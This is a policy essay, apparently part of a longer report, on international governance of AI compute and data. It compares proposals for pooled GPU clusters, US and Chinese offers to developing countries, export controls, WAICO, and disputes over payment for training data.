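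Abecassis and colleagues cite Epoch AI data from October 2025 on known AI clusters, which show about 1.08 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries. The data miss many chips, but they suggest that a shared cluster of 10,000 H100s would have been a substantial addition for the six.

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have a more ambitious project in mind. They want any international effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically useful work, to consider the model of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) sets out what the project would copy:

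- votes weighted by each member's stake
- supermajorities for important decisions
- a quick interim agreement among a few countries, which they would renegotiate later
- private companies developing the technology under contract

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes that the United States hold 52% of the project's equity and votes and host half of its data centres. Another 10% of the equity would go to all countries that agreed not to train frontier models, half of it split equally and half by population. This would give poor countries a claim on the profits, but the proposal does not offer them a share of the computing time.

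### A compute bank and regional coalitions

A compute bank would let member countries draw GPU-hours from a common pool at little or no cost. The idea is linked to the New Delhi summit, but the summit did not create such a bank. The proposed MAITRI platform would only help people share existing machines.

Governments could make deposits in a compute bank in two ways. They could pledge hours on machines they control, with the machines staying where they are, or pay money that the bank would use to rent time from cloud companies. A government gives up little by pledging hours if its chips would otherwise sit idle, but it can withdraw the chips if it suddenly needs them.

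India could make a useful first deposit with five per cent of the 38,231 GPUs in its national programme. Used 70% of the time, these would supply about 11.7 million GPU-hours a year, more than four times Shikoh Gitau's estimate of Africa's present need. Private companies own most of the programme's chips, so the Indian government would have to pay for their use. At the average winning bid of about 115 rupees an hour, the deposit would cost it about $15 million a year.

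Regional groups have made more progress. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends "compute coalitions" and gives three examples: the EU's AI plan, a Brazilian programme that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative that sells AI services in local currencies. Local pricing protects customers if their currency falls against the dollar. But only the European example clearly involves several states buying hardware together.

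### Pooled purchasing and the record of vaccine buying

Countries can also buy computing power as a group without owning anything jointly. Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio proposed a "Gavi for AI" at the Internet Governance Forum, in a session recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). Gavi, founded in 2000, buys vaccines for poorer countries. Under Steibel's proposal, as at Gavi, one group would raise and account for the money, another would decide what to buy, and a third would decide who gets it.

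Alisson O'Beirne, a Canadian official, told the session that countries have more bargaining power when they act together. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI raised the difficulty that "everyone needs more" compute, including rich countries. A chip company that can already sell everything it makes has little reason to offer a buyers' club a discount.

Pooled buying can lower prices when supply can grow, as Gavi's record shows. Gavi's large, predictable orders drew more manufacturers into the market for children's vaccines. In 2016, UNICEF, which buys on Gavi's behalf, secured an average price of 84 cents a dose for a five-in-one vaccine, about half the previous price. A compute pool might get a similar result from cloud companies with spare capacity, or from Nvidia's rivals who need large customers. It would have much less effect on Nvidia's newest chips.

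Gavi also shows how much a pool can depend on donors. It asked donors for $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030, but a pledging meeting in June 2025 raised just over $9 billion. The United States, long one of its largest donors, announced at the meeting that it would stop contributing.

COVAX, the vaccine pool that Gavi helped run during the COVID-19 pandemic, is a closer precedent for a scarce and strategic product. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but had delivered fewer than 1 billion by then. It had delivered close to 2 billion when it closed at the end of 2023.

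Rich countries, including some that had paid into COVAX, signed their own contracts with manufacturers and got doses first. In March 2021 India, facing a huge wave of infections, held back exports from the Serum Institute, COVAX's main early supplier, and those shipments did not resume until November. COVAX still saved many lives, but it was created to deliver vaccines quickly, and its doses reached poorer countries late.

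The table sets out the main designs. Several leave important questions open.

| Design | Who pays | Who decides | Who gets machine time | Where the hardware stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European CERN for AI | EU, member states, companies | National representatives, with votes partly weighted by investment | Selected research programmes; paying customers for spare hours | Up to five campuses |
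| Bridge-power partnership | Members, in cash or in kind | Appointed managers under member states' oversight | Joint projects, with members' access to results tied to contributions | A few core sites in member countries |
| G7 cluster | Participating states, in shares not yet set | Not specified | Public-interest researchers | Not specified |
| Intelsat for AGI | Countries and companies that buy equity | Member states, by equity, with supermajorities for major decisions | Companies hired to build AGI | Half in the US, half in other founding states |
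| Compute bank | Governments or donors, in hours or cash | Not specified | Member countries | Depositors' or cloud companies' data centres |
| Regional coalition, as in the EU | The region's budget and participating states | A joint governing board | Researchers and companies, largely by application | Host states |
| Gavi for AI | Countries and foundations | Separate groups for money, specifications and distribution | Countries chosen by the distribution group | Sellers' data centres, or buyers' own |

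### Dividing the hours

The rule for dividing machine time matters as much as the size of the pool. Suppose 50 countries own a cluster of 10,000 GPUs and keep it busy 70% of the time. The cluster would supply about 61.3 million GPU-hours a year (10,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × 0.7). The table shows how four rules would divide those hours.

| Rule | Members that do best | Members that do worst |
|---|---|---|
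| Equal shares | 1.23 million hours each | 1.23 million hours each |
| By contribution, on CERN's scale | 12.5 million for a member paying Germany's percentage | 103,000 for a member paying Estonia's |
| By scientific merit | 4.9 million each for ten countries | 307,000 each for the other 40 |
| Half equally, half by merit | 3.1 million each for the same ten | 767,000 each for the other 40 |

In the merit rows, researchers in ten countries win 80% of the competitive hours. That share is an illustrative assumption, but established research centres usually do well in such competitions.

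Equal shares would favor small countries. One share would cover about half of Gitau's estimate for all of Africa. Many members could not use that much at first, so some of the cluster would sit idle unless they could transfer their hours. Large contributors would also object, because under CERN's contribution scale a country in Germany's position would pay 20% of the cost and receive 2% of the computing time.

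Dividing computing time by contribution would satisfy the large contributors but largely reproduce the inequality the pool is meant to reduce. Even so, the smallest member might get a reasonable deal. At $30,000 each, the cluster's chips would cost $300 million, and a country paying Estonia's percentage would owe about $505,000. Over four years it would receive about 413,000 hours of chip time at $1.22 an hour, compared with about $4 an hour to rent an older A100 from an international cloud company. Buildings, electricity and staff would offset part of that saving.

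Allocating by merit makes the best use of the machines, at least by the judges' standards, but it favours people who already have the equipment and experience to write strong proposals. For a pool intended to widen access, the mixed rule is probably the best of the four. It gives the 40 weaker countries two and a half times as much time as merit alone would, while still rewarding good projects. It would work better if unused hours from the guaranteed half returned to the competition every few months.

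### What joint compute exists in 2026

The largest working example is EuroHPC, a European partnership that buys and runs supercomputers. In 2024, according to *Compute for Good*, its members were the European Commission, 35 states and three private partners. Its Jupiter machine in Germany has 24,000 GPUs, each roughly equal to an H100. At 70% use, it could supply about 147 million GPU-hours a year, more than twice the output of the cluster in the example. Jupiter still accounts for only about 0.14% of the world's AI compute.

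EuroHPC already combines two of the rules in the table. The EU's share of computing time on each machine depends on its share of the costs, and researchers compete for much of that time.

In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues reported that the EU planned to add a second very large machine, Alice Recoque in France, in 2026 and five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If all five were built, they would hold more than 20 times as many chips as Jupiter.

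Countries can also connect the computers they already own. *AI in the EGI e-infrastructure* (2026) describes a federation that links national computing centres and scientific organisations, including CERN, and offers their combined computing and storage to researchers. Policy and funding for cross-border access is one of the main parts of the federation's strategy to 2030. Each centre can keep its own hardware, so members don't have to agree on where to build, but the federation can only share what they make available.

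Poorer countries have far less. At Steibel's session, O'Beirne described a $10 million commitment by Canada's development research agency, working with the British foreign ministry, to develop an "equal compute network". If it all went on renting A100s at international cloud prices, the money would buy 2.4 to 2.7 million GPU-hours, about a year of Africa's need by Gitau's estimate. In 2024, Switzerland launched the International Computation and AI Network to give researchers in developing countries access to existing supercomputers.

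Garrido-Merchán also finds that large public compute schemes in the United States and Europe offer machine time to researchers, but that the researchers do not govern the schemes. A global pool could do better by giving users some seats on its board, as long as users from poor countries held some of those seats.

### Whether a pool would last

CERN can plan for decades because its machines last that long. Its Proton Synchrotron started up in 1959 and still supplies particles to newer accelerators. AI chips become outdated much faster. If the computing power of newly sold chips kept doubling every nine months, a pool that bought nothing new would shrink within five years to about a hundredth of its original size relative to new sales. CERN's compulsory yearly payments are therefore a better model for an AI pool than a single large donation, but CERN's charge for late joiners would need to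 change, since a new member should not pay much for chips that are about to be replaced.

The age of chips matters more for some uses than others. A frontier developer has to keep buying new ones. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive AI cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $5.7 billion in 2026, though they warn that their method is unreliable. A researcher adapting an open model for Swahili can use a five-year-old chip if it still works and the electricity is affordable.

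A host government could also cut off the other members, as India did to COVAX's customers. Abecassis and colleagues advise their partnership to use as little compute as possible in non-member states or under foreign ownership. Membership rules can also exclude countries. In an interview with Swissinfo, the researcher Rizzoli worries that the EU will shut Switzerland out of its AI projects for geopolitical reasons, as it already does to non-members in areas such as cybersecurity.

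A treaty could give an AI facility the legal immunities that CERN has, but these would not stop a host willing to break the treaty and turn off the power. Spreading the chips evenly across five countries would protect members better, since losing one host would reduce their capacity by only a fifth. MacAskill's proposal would give the leaders of all founding states access to kill switches in the data centres. That might stop the United States from seizing the project, but it would not help a member regain lost access to the computing power.

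Rich members might also abandon the pool or put their own orders first. CERN has largely escaped this problem because few members could afford a comparable collider, and nobody makes money from one. AI compute is profitable, and many of the countries that might lead a pool are already building their own. MacAskill would have members ban frontier training outside the joint project. This deals with the problem directly but demands a lot from the American companies that now lead the field. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* makes the milder suggestion that middle powers make binding commitments to buy from one another. This would give their AI companies reliable customers, but it would not by itself reserve chips for poorer countries.

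A pool for basic research could probably survive competition from its own members. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would be only about 0.06% of the world's AI compute, small enough to order well in advance or to build from chips that frontier developers no longer want. Rich countries could still buy as much compute as they liked for themselves, as long as they kept paying their dues. A pool meant to reach the frontier would have to compete with them for the newest chips every year, and COVAX lost a similar competition for vaccines even during a pandemic.

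## What the United States and China offer instead

The United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI compute. Neither government has offered to pool it or promised anyone a specific number of GPU-hours. Both prefer to deal with other countries directly. The American government wants them to buy American chips and models, and will lend some of them the money. China offers open models, training courses and membership of a new organisation in Shanghai.

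### The American case against global governance

Kratsios (2026), who led the American delegation to the New Delhi summit, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that each government should write its own AI rules to suit the people who live under them. He expects international bodies to bring bureaucracy and central control, which someone could then use for tyranny in the name of safety. In his view, dwelling on speculative risks also protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

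Kratsios urged the delegates to pursue "real AI sovereignty" instead, meaning that a country owns the best technology available and uses it for its people's benefit. He argued that no country can build every layer of AI by itself, from chips to applications, and that any country that waits until it can will fall behind. Countries should buy the best parts now, which he takes to be American, while their own companies work on theirs. American firms would build the data centre and hand it over to the buyer.

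Much of this is sensible. Even the United States depends on one Taiwanese company for nearly all its leading chips. Kratsios also says that developing countries face two extra barriers, money and technical skill, and Shikoh Gitau and Saurabh Garg made a similar point at the same summit.

"It's yours" is too simple, because the owner of a data centre still needs replacement chips and software updates, and the American government can stop both. Kratsios points to encryption that keeps a buyer's data under the buyer's control, but that does not guarantee the next delivery of chips.

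His case against global governance also applies mostly to global regulation. A UN fund that bought GPU-hours for African researchers would not regulate anyone, and he gave no separate reason to oppose such a fund.

### The export programme and Pax Silica

An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies put together packages covering chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government helps to sell them abroad. In New Delhi, Kratsios added financing schemes. The Export-Import Bank, the US International Development Finance Corporation, two other American agencies and a new World Bank fund have started AI programmes for developing countries. A branch of the Peace Corps will send technical volunteers.

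Kratsios did not say how much the agencies would lend. He said the four largest American AI companies plan to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Those companies compete with foreign buyers for scarce chips, and a ministry in Nairobi is unlikely to be served before them.

The legal affairs site Lawfare points to a gap in the American offer. The government has shut down USAID, its main aid agency, which ran most of its digital development work, and many of those programmes have lost their funding. Volunteers may replace some of the lost expertise, but export loans are a poor substitute for grants that trained officials and engineers.

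The strategic side of the offer is Pax Silica, an alliance the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of critical minerals, chips and AI models among friendly countries. India joined on 20 February 2026, during the summit, and signed a separate AI partnership with the United States the same day, according to Gulf Today (2026). Prokerala's *AI security* (2026) reports that by June the alliance had 24 members, and 35 countries had signed a looser statement on AI opportunity.

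Members can share in investment projects, while countries that sign only the statement get little beyond a declared common purpose. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, gave Prokerala examples of projects, including $50 million in aid for an AI logistics platform in Panama and an economic security zone in the Philippines.

In January, when the Pax Silica alliance had eight signatories, Helberg said that partners, including Gulf states, would have to adopt "very specific, pretty strict standards", according to MEXC's *US will 'trust but verify' in Pax Silica AI coalition* (2026). Ten countries went further in November by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United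 States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The signatories will set up five working groups but have not agreed to any immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

The benefits can also be unpopular in the places that receive them. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against the planned hub in their country, which would cover about 3,000 football fields. People who live next to such a site may see it as a foreign base even if their government calls it sovereign infrastructure.

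### Chip export controls since 2025

American export controls determine who can take up the offer. Since late 2023, sellers have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to more than 40 countries, including China and the Gulf states. The Trump administration dropped the broader diffusion rule but kept these older controls, and has changed its mind several times about what China may buy.

| Date | What the American government did |
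|---|---|
| January 2025 | Published the diffusion rule, which also covered the unpublished weights of the most capable models |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules |
| May 2025 | Announced the repeal of the diffusion rule, days before companies had to comply |
| July and August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 after all, in return for 15% of the revenue |
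| November 2025 | Approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each for companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of the much stronger H200 to China case by case, in return for 25% of the revenue |

Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter can send China up to half as many such chips as it sells to American customers. Nvidia's newest generation stayed off limits. As of that month, most African countries needed no licence, so their main obstacle was the price of the chips.

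These reversals also matter to buyers outside China, because a data centre takes a year or more to plan and build, and in 2025 the H20 went from legal to restricted and back within about four months. The United States relaxed its chip curbs for the UAE after the country's support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. A government that gains access through political support could lose it if relations with the United States worsen.

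China's government describes the controls as an attempt to preserve American dominance by breaking up supply chains, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. The United States replies that advanced chips have military uses. Both descriptions can be true of the same rule. The security argument is harder to reconcile with a policy of allowing chip exports in return for a share of the revenue.

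### What China proposes and what it has pledged

China's government wants global rules for AI and wants the UN to have an important role in making them. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative asserts every country's equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive blocs. Xi repeated the main points in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He called for open-source development, common technical standards and help for the Global South. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a clear reference to American export controls. His description of AI as a product of humanity's collective wisdom resembles the argument from contribution that civil society groups make.

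His specific pledges were much smaller. Over five years China will:

- provide 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars for developing countries
- develop AI application centres with six regional and international groups, among them the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations
- help 30 countries to use its AI weather-warning system

There are 1,000 training places a year, which would give seven or eight to each of the roughly 130 developing countries in the UN's Group of 77 if divided equally. The weather system may well do more good, since early storm warnings save lives even in countries that lack programmers.

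Xi pledged no compute. China probably has little to spare, since its share of the world's compute is small and Huawei produces far less of it than Nvidia. Models and courses are much easier to share because China does not have to give up any chips.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". China had proposed the organisation a year earlier but did not win formal approval then.

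The first members included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and 10 African countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Kazakhstan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos also signed. Eight more countries followed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, as 千龙网's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports. By November there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

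The agreement covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), an article for Xinhua, China's state news agency, sets out the organisation's priorities. The organisation will put capacity-building first, through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, encourage shared open-source work, and support the UN's Global Digital Compact.

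Neither the foreign ministry's summary nor the Xinhua article mentions compute or a budget. The matching service resembles India's proposed MAITRI platform and has the same weakness, because it depends on someone supplying resources to match. WAICO has a firmer legal basis than the New Delhi charter, though, because its members join by treaty. *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (北京日报, 2026) records that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. It was the first to do so, and the organisation was not yet fully operational.

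Observers disagree about how WAICO relates to the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) calls it a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. But António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is legally outside the UN because it answers to its members, not the General Assembly. Guterres also said that a handful of countries cannot govern AI and that every nation needs "a seat at the table". With 38 members, WAICO does not yet meet that standard.

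### The UN record, and why both endorsed the New Delhi declaration

The two governments' records on AI at the UN used to look similar. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on capacity-building, both by consensus. In August 2025 it created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325, again without a recorded vote, so neither country is on record voting for or against the Dialogue itself.

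In February 2026, China voted for the appointment of the panel's members and the United States voted against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American diplomats objected that the UN was overstepping its mandate. That month Kratsios complained that the Dialogue maintains "a general atmosphere of fear".

Yet both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a few days later. Brookings finds the American endorsement noteworthy given the refusal in Paris and the administration's withdrawal from several multilateral organisations. The simplest explanation is that the text imposed no obligations and left export controls untouched. It also avoided the UN mechanisms that the Americans dislike and included language about development that China could repeat in Shanghai.

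India's role as host probably mattered as well. The United States was about to welcome India into Pax Silica, and publicly refusing to endorse the declaration would have been awkward. Kratsios warned countries in the same speech against "purely symbolic" international efforts, although the declaration his government endorsed fits that description.

### What a recipient gains and risks

| | American offer | Chinese offer |
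|---|---|---|
| Speed | Construction can begin once a buyer has money, electricity and any licence it needs, but chips are scarce | Anyone can download the open models today; WAICO is still starting up |
| Price | Roughly market prices, with public loans for some buyers | Free weights and some free training, but users must pay for compute |
| Dependence | On American chips, software and often operators | On Chinese developers for new models, and usually on someone else for chips |
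| Conditions | Security standards, and pressure to stay out of WAICO | No stated limits on a member's own AI or its other partnerships |
| Withdrawal | The government can refuse licences, and companies can end their service | Nobody can recall a downloaded model, but China could stop the release of new ones |

Only the American offer could bring a country a large amount of compute soon. Whether it is good value depends on how much of that compute the country uses. Suppose the country borrows $30 million for 1,000 chips and repays about $7.1 million a year for five years, at 6% interest. If the chips are busy 70% of the time, each costs about $1.16 per hour of use. At the 22% rate of use reported in India, each costs about $3.70. Neither figure includes electricity, buildings or staff. For about $3.70 an hour, the country could instead rent an older A100 chip and stop paying when it has no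 work to run.

China's open models suit countries with modest needs and good engineers. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expects much of the rest of the world to prefer them to American frontier models "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). One risk is political, because Chinese law requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Kratsios promises that American models come without "embedded political orthodoxies". Users can retrain an open model to remove some of its political slant, but only if they notice it.

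Open models are also a poor basis for a long-term plan if the supply stops. Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to some of China's leading models, according to a Reuters report in the South African outlet TechCentral. A country would keep the weights it already had, but they would fall behind the frontier. American users face a similar risk with hosted models, which is worse in the short run because access can end in a day, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

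The obvious strategy for a country is to take the best parts of each offer, for instance by running a Chinese model on American chips. WAICO seems to allow this. According to 孙 and 周, membership does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or put unnecessary limits on its AI development.

The United States may not allow members of its Pax Silica alliance to join WAICO as well. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement. Under the draft, a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. TechCentral quotes the letter's warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The officials did not name WAICO, but one told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica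 and WAICO.

The letter was still a draft, and Reuters could not establish when officials would send it or whether they would change it first. It is about joining organisations, so a company in a Pax Silica country could presumably still download a Chinese model. But El-Taher (2026), writing for the Egyptian site Al Manassa, points out that countries relying on American technology may also face export controls on chips and restrictions on dealing with Chinese companies.

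### Whether competition widens access more than a charter

Supporters of supplier competition can point out that it has so far done more than any charter to get AI to more people quickly. Chinese companies publish strong models for free, partly to win users abroad. The United States dropped a rule that had put India in a second tier, and now lends money to countries it wants as customers. Both governments announced new help for developing countries within five months of each other in 2026, while the UN's fund still had no money.

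The Cold War offers some support for this view. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, but Egypt still got the dam because it could turn to the Soviet Union, which later financed the project. The Soviet government also opened a university in Moscow in 1960 for students from newly independent countries. According to Lawfare, China's and Russia's AI courses could fill similar gaps today.

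Rival suppliers court countries that have something they want. Kazakhstan has critical minerals, Panama has the canal, and the Gulf states have money and cheap energy. A small, poor country with none of these can join WAICO and send a few people on courses, but suppliers are unlikely to compete to build it a data centre. A charter based on need would give such countries priority.

Competition also weakens once a country has committed. Suppose the American package is worth 6 to a country and the Chinese one 4, and that changing suppliers later would cost it 3. Before the country chooses, the Americans have to offer more than 4. Afterwards, they could cut the package to just over 1 and the country would still not gain by leaving. Switching is costly because engineers write software for particular chips and ministries build their services around particular models. An exclusive alliance would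 raise the cost further.

Both suppliers could also restrict access to their most capable models. If American companies keep theirs for approved customers and China limits exports of its own, a buyer cannot use competition between the two to get access. That may be the right policy for models that help people build weapons, but the countries left out would have no say in which models are restricted.

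Countries could have both competition and a charter. Governments could agree not to punish a country for buying AI technology from both blocs, with exceptions for weapons and other dangerous uses. This rule would require no GPU-hours and would preserve the bargaining power that makes competition useful. China's description of WAICO fits the rule fairly well. The United States would be harder to persuade, since the rule would forbid much of what its officials wrote in the August draft.

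## Who should control and be paid for data

Shikoh Gitau's idea that technology companies should pay for African data with compute would give poorer countries something to bargain with. Developers want data that many of these countries have, such as speech in languages that barely appear online. But a government can't trade data the way it trades chips, and campaigners for a fairer AI economy disagree about whether it should trade data at all.

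### Why data is harder to bargain with than compute

Data is easy to share because copying a dataset leaves the original intact, but it is hard to sell because a buyer can pass on copies that the seller can't take back. Garrido-Merchán warns that a commons becomes unstable if its members can take from it without contributing to its upkeep.

Data may also describe identifiable people. A health ministry can lend out its GPUs without consulting patients, but it should consult them before sharing their scans. Removing names doesn't always protect them, because in a small village an age and a rare diagnosis may be enough to identify someone. Other data, such as a recording of a healer explaining the uses of local plants, is sensitive for a whole community.

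Countries short of chips often don't hold the data about themselves either. Foreign platforms store their citizens' posts and photographs, and developers have already copied much of their public web text. The data that governments and local institutions still control is mostly unpublished, such as hospital scans, crop surveys and broadcasters' archives. They can set terms before releasing this data, but for anything already copied, they can only ask whoever has the copies to pay.

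### Open sharing, the right to refuse, and payment

The simplest proposal is to put datasets into common repositories that anyone can use. A laboratory in Dakar could then build on a collection made in Nairobi without negotiating with anyone. *AI development is being hijacked by Big Tech and rich nations* (Rajani, 2024) supports data commons that reward people for curating missing or underrepresented data. Rajani runs an AI company and sat on the UN advisory body. Governments or donors would probably have to fund the rewards, since free datasets would bring in little revenue.

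The civil society coalitions that wrote to the Geneva dialogue in July 2026 want countries and communities to have more control over data. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that they reject "one-size-fits-all" rules for data that crosses borders and ask for rules that respect "development sovereignty". This seems to mean that each country could decide which data leaves, and on what terms, based on its own development plans. The coalitions also want communities to have a say over the use and re-use of non-personal data, which most privacy laws don't cover. The CARE principles, written for Indigenous peoples' data, similarly give authority over data to the group it concerns.

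State control of data can conflict with community control. A ministry might sell recordings that the speakers want to keep private, or invoke sovereignty to stop journalists from publishing embarrassing figures. Garrido-Merchán describes two arrangements that would put someone other than the ministry in charge. In a data trust, a trustee has a legal duty to act for the people the data concerns. In a data cooperative, the members own the collection jointly, as a credit union's members own the credit union.

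Strict control also makes it harder for a country with few chips to rent computing power abroad, because its data is not allowed to leave the country. Federated learning partly avoids this problem. For example, a developer can send a model to several hospitals, have each one train it on its own records, and combine the resulting changes to the model's internal numbers without collecting the records. But each hospital needs some computing power of its own, and the changes it sends back can still reveal something about its patients.

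The third position is that developers should pay for data. Rajani describes the advisory body's global data framework as a marketplace for anonymised data, with ways to compensate the people who created it. This could save a small archive from finding buyers and drafting contracts by itself. Anonymising the data makes it harder to pay its creators, though, because a marketplace that has no record of who a recording came from can pay only the institution that supplied it.

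That may not matter much, since the payments to individuals would be tiny. If a developer paid $10 million for a collection of speech in a language with ten million speakers, each speaker would get a dollar. If the money were pooled instead, it would buy roughly the 2.5 million GPU-hours that Gitau says Africa needs in a year, at international cloud prices.

A marketplace would also have to compete with free copying. Rajani notes that Japanese law lets developers train on copyrighted material even if they obtained it illegally. Since 2019, EU law has let developers mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner opts out, though Rajani describes it as requiring the owner's explicit permission. Developers can choose where to train, so sellers will mostly be limited to charging for data that isn't available online.

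### Whether openness feeds the largest firms

Chandrasekhar and Ávila object to the New Delhi declaration even though they have long supported open data and open-source software. They fear that small countries will spend money and energy building open collections in good faith, "just to become a global training and experimentation resource" for the largest AI companies. Anyone may copy such a collection, but only firms with a lot of compute can turn it into a leading product, which they can then sell back to the country that built the collection.

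Companies already use a lot of free material, including open software. Chandrasekhar and Ávila cite an estimate that open software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users, and that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without it. Unpaid volunteers maintain some of it. Listing open tools and datasets on the summit's proposed Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for sharing successful uses of AI, would not by itself solve the problem of unpaid work. In their view, a commons also needs rules that return value to the people who maintain it and give them a say in its future.

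They favour keeping the data open under new licences that let anyone reuse a collection but require something in return, either money for upkeep or a share of infrastructure. A trust or cooperative could check that users comply. They also mention proposals for a tax on AI, which could pay for libraries and archives.

The argument is strong on who profits but weaker on whether the country loses by sharing. People whose phones begin to recognize Hausa benefit even if an American company benefits more, and local researchers still have the collection. If the country kept it closed, the large companies might leave the language out. Sharing does more serious damage when it uses money that a library needed for something else, or when a foreign product drives a local one out of business.

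Reciprocal licences would be hard to enforce against a company that doesn't disclose what it trained on. They may also have little force in a country such as Japan, where a developer can train on data without the owner's permission. Wikipedia has found a more practical method, which is to keep its text free but charge AI companies for bulk access through a dedicated connection. It began charging after their crawlers flooded its site with traffic. The companies are paying for a reliable service, which Wikipedia can withhold.

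### How a trade agreement could override a charter

Meanwhile, governments are accepting binding rules on data in trade agreements. The United States and Indonesia signed one on 19 February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. Article 3.2(b) of the *Indonesia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) commits Indonesia to "ensuring the transfer of data by electronic means across trusted borders". The clause allows for "appropriate protection", but the main text does not define that phrase or "trusted borders".

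Suppose a charter promised communities the right to keep recordings of their language in their own country, and an American company wanted to move a copy from Jakarta to Virginia to train on it. If Indonesia blocked the transfer, the United States could call that a breach and respond under its own law, probably with tariffs. Indonesia could argue that the block was appropriate protection, but a voluntary charter would not strengthen its legal case.

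Other clauses would affect other promises.

| What a charter might promise | What Indonesia agreed to | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers pay a levy for data | No digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, in law or in fact | A levy on only the largest developers would fall mainly on American firms, so it might count as discrimination |
| Developers share technology in return for access | No requirement to hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business | Indonesia could ask for this only in government purchasing |
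| Countries agree binding data rules among themselves | Talks with the United States before any new digital trade agreement that endangers essential American interests | The United States would hear of such a plan early and could press Indonesia to drop it |

A ministry that licenses its own dataset is probably in a stronger position. If the ministry refuses a license, the company can still do business in Indonesia, so asking for GPU-hours or a copy of the finished model in exchange for the data should not break the rule on technology.

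The duties on data transfer apply only to Indonesia. In an earlier arrangement, from July 2025, Indonesia recognised American data protection as "adequate", which allows American firms to take Indonesians' personal data out of the country, as Rianto explains in *Between Trade and Trust*. Rianto thinks Indonesia should eventually seek a privacy framework that binds both sides. Critics quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Data protection at stake in the Indonesia-US trade agreement* (2026) think the new agreement may violate Indonesia's constitution.

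The agreement takes effect 90 days after both governments certify that they have completed their legal procedures, and either side can leave with 30 days' notice. Indonesia could therefore leave to join a stronger charter, but it would risk losing its lower tariffs. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026), by CCIA, an association of technology companies, covers similar American agreements with at least nine other economies, including Malaysia, Bangladesh, Argentina and Jordan.

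### What happened when countries tried to charge for genetic data

Governments have spent more than thirty years on a similar problem. Companies develop medicines, cosmetics and crops from plants and microbes, many of them found in poorer countries. The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 recognised each state's right to control access to these genetic resources. Under the Nagoya Protocol, adopted in 2010, a company that wants to study a plant normally needs the consent of the plant's country of origin and an agreement on how to share any benefits, perhaps through royalties or joint research. The company's own government is supposed to check that it obtained both.

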